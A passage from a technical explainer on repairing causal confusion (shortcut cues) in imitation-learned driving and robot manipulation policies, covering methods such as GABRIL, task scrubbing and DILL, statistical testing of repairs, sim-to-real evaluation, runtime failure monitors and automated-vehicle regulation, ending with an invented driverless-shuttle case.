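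Park, Seo and colleagues also tested OREO on driving policies for CARLA, trained on 150 demonstrations. With OREO, the success rate rose from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on longer routes with other road users. They had not planted a cue in this test, so OREO may have helped by reducing ordinary overfitting. In the Atari experiments, training took six hours with OREO instead of three.

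OREO suits a cue that occupies its own part of the image, such as a dashboard light. It is poorly suited to a cue such as camera viewpoint, which affects every object at once. It also hides pedestrians as readily as dashboards, so during part of training the policy must predict the expert's action without the true cause.

### Using a person's gaze

If the demonstrator is a person, an eye tracker can record which parts of the scene the person looked at. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use this to guide the network during training. For each frame, they make a map with a bright spot where the expert looked, plus fainter and wider spots for the frames just before and after. They then add a penalty to the usual loss:

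total loss = cloning loss + λ × mean squared difference between the network's activation map and the gaze map

The activation map shows how active the last convolutional layer is at each place in the image. The policy doesn't need gaze data after training.

The method assumes that the spurious cue doesn't affect where the expert looks. Under this assumption, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the cue doesn't affect a policy whose features contain only what is needed to reproduce the gaze map. They acknowledge that a useful policy needs more information than that, so the proof doesn't cover the networks they train.

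The table gives the average improvement in score over behavioral cloning for several methods, compared on 15 Atari games using 1,160 minutes of human play.

| Method | Original games | Games with the previous action on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO and GABRIL together | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Dropout guided by gaze | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| Dropout guided by gaze, with GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |
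| Biswas and colleagues' contrastive method | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The contrastive method makes two copies of each image. In the first, it blurs the regions the expert ignored, and in the second, it blurs the regions the expert looked at. It then trains the network so that its features for the original image are similar to those for the first copy and different from those for the second.

The planted digit is an easy test for methods that use gaze, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues added it to the training images and it probably never attracted the players' attention. Real drivers glance at their dashboards, and when they do, the gaze map would highlight the cue there.

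In CARLA, GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. The contrastive method came second but trained much more slowly. These figures come from one trained policy per method, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to chance in training.

Collecting gaze data requires extra equipment but little extra work from the expert, and in two of the games the method still performed reasonably well when only 20% of the data included gaze. The weight λ needs tuning, since the values used for Atari and CARLA differed by a factor of 100,000. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say that the method is not designed for the copycat problem. Gaze can direct a network away from a digit on the screen, but past motion has no single location in the image.

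*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) replaces the eye tracker with a vision-language model. It shows the model 25 evenly spaced frames from each demonstration to gather context and a vocabulary of objects, then builds attention maps and applies a similar penalty to the last convolutional layer. The method therefore works on old demonstrations without gaze data. But the model can only judge what probably matters in the scene, whereas gaze gives some evidence of what this expert attended to. If the model leaves an unusual hazard out of the map, training will discourage the policy from responding to it. A developer can check for such omissions in the maps of the frames just before the expert changes action.

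### Letting the expert mark what matters

Suppose a bowl always stands 10 cm to the left of the cup that a robot must pick up. "Go to the cup" and "go 10 cm to the right of the bowl" then fit the demonstrations equally well. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, let the person who gives the demonstrations supply the missing information. The person sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and names other relevant things aloud, such as an indicator light. Training then has two phases:

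1. Black out everything in the images except the marked and named objects, and train the policy on what remains. Some of its features must also match the measured positions of the markers.
2. Freeze that policy and train a second encoder to produce the same features from the full images, with the markers edited out.

The second phase lets the robot work without markers or spoken prompts, but it can also bring back the original fault. If the bowl is beside the cup in every full image, the second encoder can use the bowl to predict the cup's position. Dai and colleagues reduce this risk with optional "play data", which are extra images of the objects in new arrangements, labeled with the relevant objects and positions but without demonstrated actions.

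In one simulated task, a robot learned to pick up a red block from the left and right sides of a table and was tested with the block in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded in this test, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL also received as many play scenes as demonstrations, each labeled with the block's exact position, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the expert's explanation from that of the extra labels.

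The method takes little human effort. In a coffee-making task, people attached the markers in less than 15 seconds. It suits robot arms better than cars, because a developer can't attach markers to pedestrians. It also requires the expert to know what mattered to their decisions, and an expert acting out of habit may not know.

### Task scrubbing

A VLA that infers its task from the camera viewpoint needs a different repair, because it needs visual input to act but shouldn't use that input to choose the task. Gerigk and colleagues propose task scrubbing, which makes visual input an unreliable cue to the task during training.

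A small classifier is trained to identify the task from the average of the image tokens. A gradient-reversal layer between the classifier and the visual part of the policy passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. If raising a visual weight would help the classifier, the reversed gradient lowers that weight. As the classifier learns to identify the task, the visual network therefore learns to produce features that make it fail.

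The full loss is the usual action loss plus w times the classifier's loss, where w controls how strongly the classifier affects training. The visual features keep changing as the two networks are trained against each other, but the instruction stays the same, so it becomes easier for the policy to identify the task from the instruction. The policy then relies more on the instruction, even though the image features still contain the cue.

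The table gives averages over three training runs on the two LIBERO tasks with very different viewpoints.

| Policy | Success in the crossed test | Shortcut rate | Success with the usual view |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

The π0.5 average is misleading because scrubbing worked in two of the three runs, but in the third the shortcut rate stayed near 90%. A developer who trained once could have concluded either that the method works or that it does nothing. Scrubbing also worked poorly on π0.5 when the background was the cue. The shortcut rate fell from 100% to 39%, but success with the usual background dropped from 97% to 57%.

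On the real two-armed robot, with cup color and a blue towel as cues, SmolVLA's success in the crossed test rose from 47.5% to 92.5%, and its shortcut rate fell from 27.5% to 0%. These results come from one training run per condition.

Scrubbing adds almost no computation, but it requires a task label for every demonstration and a trainable visual network. If that network is frozen, the developer has to add a small trainable layer. Choosing w is harder. Gerigk and colleagues chose it for each policy and task pair from the crossed-test results of one run, and the values in simulation ranged from 0.175 to 12. They have no reliable way to choose it from ordinary tests. Using crossed tests both to set w and to report success may also make the results look somewhat better than they would be on a new cue.

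All the experiments had only two tasks. With many tasks, the image often provides legitimate information about which ones are possible. For example, a robot can't wash a cup in a room without a sink. It is still unknown whether scrubbing would also weaken that information.

### LangForce and DILL

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, start from the same problem but try to reward use of the instruction. They compare two predictions of the expert's action a, one from the image v alone and one from the image and the instruction ℓ. The quantity to maximise is

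log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)]

In the kitchen, 95 of 100 demonstrations put the mug on the shelf and 5 put it in the sink. A policy that follows the instruction perfectly would score log(1/0.95) = 0.05 on a shelf demonstration and log(1/0.05) = 3.0 on a sink demonstration. The few sink demonstrations, where the instruction makes a difference, therefore count for much more. If every demonstration used the shelf, the score would be log(1) = 0, and there would be nothing to reward. By this reasoning, the method needs some scenes that occur with more than one instruction.

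Lian and colleagues train with a loss that differs from this formula. They add 64 learnable tokens, which attend only to the image in one branch and to both the image and the instruction in the other. The extra loss trains the image-only tokens to make the instruction easier to predict. But those tokens can't contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks, so the theory doesn't fully explain why the method helps.

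The method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training data. Adding the tokens without the new loss raised it to 57.5%. On a real robot arm trained to pick up four kinds of vegetable in the same scene, success rose from 59% to 81% over 120 trials.

Another of the paper's benchmarks, RoboCasa, is a weaker test of instruction following, because a policy trained without any instructions succeeded 44.7% of the time, close to the ordinary policy's 47.8%. LangForce reached 52.6%. These are all success rates, so they don't measure how often a failing robot was attempting the wrong task.

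DILL, from Kim and colleagues, instead teaches the policy which visual differences to ignore. It first trains two video encoders. The task encoder learns to give the same clip similar features when its viewpoint, background or lighting changes. The domain encoder learns to give different clips similar features when they share the same appearance. A further loss penalizes overlap between the two sets of features. The policy then learns to predict the task features of the next few frames and uses that prediction to choose its action.

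In the test that swapped left and right camera views, DILL reduced the shortcut score from 0.73 to 0.05 and raised success from 0% to 58%. Kim and colleagues also used the same augmented data to train a version that predicted ordinary future features. That version never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.65. Predicting future features is therefore not enough to remove the shortcut if those features still contain information about the viewpoint.

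Predicting future task features may not be necessary either. On a real robot, DILL raised the success rate with swapped cues from 30% to 80% and eliminated the shortcut behavior. A version that used current task features instead of future ones did about as well, with 83% success and no shortcut behavior. Predicting future features had a small advantage when the lighting, background or other visual conditions changed.

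Most of the effort in DILL goes into preparation. Kim and colleagues trained the encoders on about 158,000 recorded robot runs and had to decide in advance which kinds of visual change to include. Other developers can reuse the encoders without retraining them. The method doesn't address cues such as an object's usual position, and it can remove useful information if the background matters to the task.

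| Method | Most suitable when | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Task scrubbing | The developer has task labels and can run crossed tests | Choosing w, and uneven results between training runs |
| LangForce | Some scenes occur with several instructions | Little to learn from if each scene has only one |
| DILL | The cue is a known kind of visual change | Large-scale training of the encoders |

### Adjusting for the driving context

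Tang, Zhou and colleagues apply a standard formula from causal inference, backdoor adjustment, to the VAD planner. Suppose S is something in the scene, Y is the plan, and Z is a context that affects both. Then

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, z) × P(z)

where the sum runs over every context z. In an invented example, S is a car ahead that brakes, and Z is whether the road has a junction. When the car ahead brakes, the expert slows down 90% of the time at junctions and 60% elsewhere. Junctions make up 20% of all driving but 80% of the moments when the car ahead brakes. In the recordings, the expert therefore slows down in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of those moments. Weighting the contexts by how common they are overall gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66%. The difference arises because junctions are overrepresented among the moments when the car ahead brakes.

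A real planner has no list of contexts, so CausalVAD makes one. It collects the internal features that a trained VAD produces for objects, map elements and moving road users, and groups them into 10, 3 and 6 clusters respectively. The new planner estimates the part of each feature that is predictable from these clusters and subtracts some of it before planning.

This only loosely follows the formula. The clusters come from a planner that may be confused, and nothing ensures that they represent confounders rather than true causes. The training loss is also the same as VAD's, so the added modules can learn whatever improves imitation. Repeating the experiment with random clusters would show how much of the benefit comes from the contexts and how much from the larger network.

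The evidence is not only open-loop. The table compares CausalVAD with VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD that it builds on.

| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error, nuScenes | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Collision rate, nuScenes | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| NAVSIM score | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Bench2Drive driving score, closed loop | 42.7 | 49.8 |
| Bench2Drive success rate, closed loop | 14.2% | 19.4% |

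The closed-loop gain of 7 points is somewhat larger than the difference between runs of a single model, which can be about 5 points. The gain is evidence of better driving, but not of what caused the improvement.

The tests of reliance on speed are open-loop and less convincing. Setting the speed reading to zero raised VAD-tiny's displacement error from 0.74 m to 6.94 m and CausalVAD's from 0.54 m to 4.80 m, about a ninefold increase for both. Halving the reading raised both errors to about five times their original values. CausalVAD was clearly less sensitive than VAD-tiny only when the reading was set to an unrealistic 100 m/s. CausalVAD's adjustment applies to objects, the map and other road users, and not directly to speed, so a developer whose car won't move again after stopping has little reason to expect it to help.

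### Asking the expert about the policy's own rollouts

DAgger can correct a policy's reliance on a spurious cue even if nobody has identified the cue. It collects expert labels for the states that the policy itself reaches, and the policy's mistakes lead to states where following the cue gives the wrong action.

In the brake-light example, the faulty policy never brakes, so the light stays off throughout its rollouts. If hazards are as common in the rollouts as in the recordings, the expert labels 20% of the rollout steps "brake". Adding rollouts equal to 14% of the original data would then make braking the better guess when the light is off and the hazard detector fires.

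Wen and colleagues' results suggest how many expert answers DAgger can need for a simple robot. With 100 answers, DAgger did about as well as their adversarial method on several robots. With 1,000, it earned a higher average reward than their method on all five robots tested with that number, including 2170 compared with 1296 on Walker2d. If the expert is a program in a simulator, as in much CARLA research, 1,000 answers take almost no effort to collect, and using DAgger is simpler than designing a new loss.

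A human expert answers more slowly and less reliably, because it is hard to choose a steering angle for a still image without feeling the car respond. The rollouts can also be dangerous, since a car has to fail to brake before the expert can correct it. Methods that use only recordings therefore have a clear advantage on real roads.

DAgger also depends on the rollouts including cases where the cue leads to the wrong action. A copycat policy creates these cases itself, because a car that waits at a green light keeps producing examples of the mistake. But a VLA that follows the camera viewpoint does the right task as long as the developer pairs each task with its usual viewpoint, so the expert has nothing to correct. The developer would have to deliberately pair tasks with other viewpoints, and recording a few bridge demonstrations may be just as easy.

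## Checking the repair before deployment

After choosing a repair, a developer has to convince someone else that it worked. A reviewer, preferably someone who didn't build the repair, should set a pass mark for each of four tests before anyone runs them.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The original failure has stopped | Rollouts in which the old cue and the true cause call for different actions | The policy still acts on the cue |
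| True causes still affect the action | Add and remove the pedestrian, traffic light or target object | The action stays the same, or changes in the wrong direction |
| Ordinary performance holds | Old and new policies on the same everyday tasks | A drop larger than the agreed margin |
| No other cue has replaced the old one | Repeat every earlier cue test on both policies | A cue affects the new policy more than the old one |

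The same trained network has to pass all four tests, because a policy can pass one by failing another. For example, a policy that never stops the car would fail a stopping test but pass a test that only checks for failures to restart.

Hiding one cue doesn't change the training objective, so the policy may learn an easily missed replacement that predicts the action almost as well, such as the shift between camera frames in place of the speed reading. Testing ten cues at the 5% significance level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so a suspicious result needs a second test on new scenes. The reviewer should also look for anything the new policy's remaining failures have in common, since nobody can list every cue in advance.

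### Tests that the repair was not tuned on

Suppose a developer tries 20 settings of a repair and tests each in 20 crossed episodes. Even if every setting leaves a true shortcut rate of 10%, the chance that at least one shows no shortcuts is about 93%. The developer would then choose that setting and report a rate of zero.

The remedy is to keep two sets of tests, one that the developer uses freely to choose the repair and its settings, and one that the reviewer keeps and uses once. If the policy fails the reviewer's tests and the developer changes the repair in response, the reviewer needs a new set. The reviewer's tests also shouldn't select objects with the same formula as the repair, because that made one of CADET's probes impossible to fail.

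If a robot used the camera viewpoint to decide which task to perform, the reserved tests should include viewpoints and viewpoint-task pairings that the developer never used for tuning. It helps to score new viewpoints and new pairings separately, because a new viewpoint can cause failures just by being unfamiliar.

The developer should also train the repaired policy several times with different random seeds. If the repair fails in one training run out of three, as task scrubbing did on π0.5, there is a 30% chance that three runs would all succeed and a 4% chance that eight would. These runs measure how reliable the repair method is, but they don't replace tests of the particular network that will be released.

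### How many runs are enough

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a policy with a 5% failure rate does this well |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 36% |
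| 60 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Under 0.001% |

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) reports that most robotics studies use about 20 to 40 physical trials. Even a policy that succeeds in all 40 trials could still have a failure rate of 7.2%.

A single failure in 60 runs raises the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 runs for a bound of 5% and 473 for a bound of 1%. The reviewer has to choose the plan before testing, because adding runs after a bad result until the total looks acceptable makes the bound too low.

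Showing that ordinary performance has not dropped takes more runs. If the original and repaired policies both succeed 90% of the time, the developer needs about 450 runs of each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 5 percentage points. Running both policies in the same scenes can reduce this number.

### Why repeated runs of one scene are not independent

Suppose a developer runs a policy 30 times in each of 10 scenes and sees no failures. If the 300 runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1.0%. But if the policy behaves almost identically every time it meets a scene, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 10 would, and the bound is about 26%.

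Usually the outcomes within a scene are only partly alike. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs per scene and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same scene. With r = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 19. New scenes therefore add much more evidence than new repetitions, and successive frames from one drive add very little.

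The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. If 300 successful drives include five green lights on empty roads, the upper bound on the restart failure rate in that situation is 45%.

### Simulation, replay and physical trials

| Kind of test | Driving | Manipulation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of junctions with chosen lights and traffic | Any pairing of task, object and viewpoint | Images and physics differ from reality |
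| Closed-loop replay | A reconstructed drive in which the car can leave its recorded path | A digital copy of a real table and its objects | Other road users may not react, and images get worse away from the recorded views |
| Physical trials | A closed track, then roads with a safety driver | The real robot and objects | Few trials, and some failures are too dangerous to test |

How well passing a test in simulation predicts success on a real robot depends heavily on the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three manipulation simulators with real robots, using five VLAs, 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones. The table shows how closely each simulator's ranking of the policies matched their ranking on real robots, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

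| Simulator | Changed lighting or image quality | Changed layout | Reworded instruction | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real ranking exactly when instructions were reworded, but had no relation to it under visual changes. A developer who had fixed a policy's reliance on a lighting cue would therefore learn little from VLA-Arena about which version was better. The individual correlations are rough because each is based on only five policies, and two unrelated rankings of five have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time by chance.

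Fine-tuning the policies on a small amount of REALM data raised the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. But checking a fine-tuned copy for causal confusion means testing a different network from the one the developer will release, and the extra training could itself weaken or strengthen the policy's reliance on a cue.

Simulators are often better for comparing policies than for predicting their success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, with one exception, but the comparison between policies came out the same. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that simulated and real success generally rose and fell together during training, even where the rates differed. A 1% upper bound on the failure rate from simulated runs therefore applies only to failures in simulation.

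Newer simulators can match real results well, but the evidence varies. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.911 with real results, over 0.59 higher than that of an earlier method, PolaRiS, on the same policies. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a neural network to generate the camera images, ranked eight policies much as a real-world leaderboard did, and the match improved with more trials. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulation directly with reality on only one task, with three policies.

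All these comparisons concern manipulation, so they don't establish how well a driving simulator predicts performance on real roads. In either field, the developer should first run the old, faulty policy in the simulator. If it doesn't fail there as it did in reality, the simulator may not reproduce the cue, and the repaired policy's success there is only weak evidence that the repair worked.

Badithela and colleagues combine the two kinds of test. They run a policy in many simulated scenes, repeat a random selection on the real robot, and use the difference to correct the simulated average. For example, a policy might succeed in 90% of all simulated scenes, while in the repeated scenes it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 80% on the real robot. The corrected estimate is then 90 − 8 = 82%. The method gives a valid confidence interval, provided the scenes are independent draws from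 those the robot will meet. In their experiments it reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20% to 25%, but it offers no benefit when the simulator is too inaccurate.

### Detecting failures at run time

Some failures will get past any affordable number of tests. Agia describes Sentinel, a monitor that runs two checks alongside a robot policy.

One check, STAC, looks for erratic plans. A policy might plan 16 steps, carry out 4 and then plan again, so two successive plans overlap for 12 steps. STAC samples many versions of each plan, measures how much the two sets differ over the shared steps, and adds up these differences during the run. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, typically the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. This limits false alarms to about 5% of successful runs of the same kind, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures STAC will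 detect.

A policy that follows a spurious cue can be consistent, as when a car waiting at a green light keeps making the same plan. In simulation, STAC detected only 44% of failures in which the policy stayed consistent. Sentinel's other check uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. Using both checks raised detection to 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate.

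On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, the combination detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. Detecting all 10 is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. In these 2024 experiments, the vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to answer. That delay might be tolerable when a car has stalled, but it is too long when a car fails to brake.

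Detectors that flag unfamiliar images are a poor substitute for checking the repair. In one simulated task with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, three such detectors raised an alarm on every successful run. Causal confusion can also cause failures in scenes that look entirely familiar.

### Logs for reconstructing a behavior

To repeat the input tests on something a deployed policy did, a developer needs a log that contains:

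- the images and other readings exactly as the network received them, with precise timestamps
- any memory carried over from earlier steps
- the version of the network and the random noise it used to generate the action
- the policy's own output, as well as the command sent after safety rules and the controller had altered it

Storing all of this continuously may cost too much. A vehicle can instead keep a rolling buffer and save it when a monitor raises an alarm or a person takes over. The buffer has to reach back to the start of the problem, such as the moment the light turned green.

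### What the rules for automated vehicles require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU but sets no maximum failure rate for a learned policy. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art, where available. They must also document their test methods, the credibility of their tools and the uncertainty of their results. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* has since amended the rules, so manufacturers should work from the consolidated text.

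Under the 2022 text, the vehicle must record events such as collisions, emergency maneuvers, system failures and requests to a remote operator. Each record includes the time, position, software version and "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". These records would not be enough for the analysis described above. A car that waits at a green light triggers no record unless it sends a request to a remote operator or detects a failure. Timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, and a policy may make ten decisions in that time. The records need not include the network's inputs, and the recording rules don't require the manufacturer to show which input caused a learned action.

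On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation on automated driving. It requires audited safety management, credible test environments, monitoring and reporting after deployment, and data storage, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The US road safety agency, NHTSA, explained in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that the draft also required a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. Each participating country must still decide whether to incorporate the rules into its own law. China is preparing more detailed mandatory standards, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

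A related UN regulation on vehicle approval is still pending. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. In the United States, NHTSA has sought to reinstate for three years a streamlined version of its incident-reporting requirements for automated driving and driver-assistance systems.

A UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that needs renewed validation and assessment. If a repair for causal confusion changes the network's weights, the old version's approval evidence would therefore not carry over to the repaired version.

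### An invented case, from complaint to release

In this invented case, a company runs driverless shuttles, and passengers complain that one stayed stopped through a green light. One month of logs contains 4,000 stops at red lights.

| Situation when the light turned green | Stops | Shuttle failed to restart within 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Other traffic nearby | 3,800 | 2 (0.05%) |
| Empty road | 200 | 36 (18%) |

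The developer runs the logged inputs through the network again and gets the same plans, which makes a timing fault unlikely. The developer then recreates the 36 failures in a simulator, with the shuttle already rolling at walking pace. The shuttle drives on in 35 of them when the light is green and in 31 when it is red, so its action depends mainly on its own motion. The training data contain only 40 starts on an empty road in 300 hours of driving.

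For the first repair, the developer hides the speed reading in half of the training examples and adds 400 recorded starts on empty roads. The tests use 300 different simulated junctions for each situation.

| Simulated test | Old policy | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, empty road: fails to restart | 57 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Red light, opposing traffic moves: sets off | 0 of 300 | 14 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

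The old policy fails in 19% of the simulated restarts, close to the 18% on real roads, so the simulator reproduces the fault. The first repair fixes this fault but introduces a more dangerous one, in which the policy takes the movement of other cars as a signal to go.

The developer adds recordings of drivers waiting at red lights while opposing traffic moves, and trains the second repair five times. One of the five networks still sets off on red in the development tests, so the company will have to repeat its checks after every retraining. Because the earlier junctions had guided the repair, the reviewer tests one of the other four networks on 300 new junctions per situation, and it passes both tests.

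The repaired policy also completes 91% of 450 ordinary routes, compared with 90% for the old policy, which rules out a drop of more than about 2 points. It still brakes for pedestrians, and none of the other cue tests shows a larger effect than before. On a closed track, it restarts in all 60 trials, each with a different arrangement of lights, weather and surroundings.

The reviewer then converts the bounds into monthly numbers. With 200 stops a month on empty roads, a 1.0% failure rate would mean 2 stalls instead of 36, and a remote operator can deal with those. But the shuttles also wait at red lights about 1,500 times a month while opposing traffic moves, and a 1.0% failure rate there would mean 15 red-light violations. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent runs without a failure, and those runs would still be simulated.

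The reviewer therefore refuses to release the policy without a safeguard. The company adds a separate red-light detector that blocks the throttle, and repeats the restart test on 300 new junctions to check whether the detector causes stalls. It causes one stall, which raises the upper bound on the stall rate to 1.6%, or about 3 stalls a month. The reviewer accepts this and approves release on the existing routes, with safety drivers on board for the first three months and a full log of every stop at a light.
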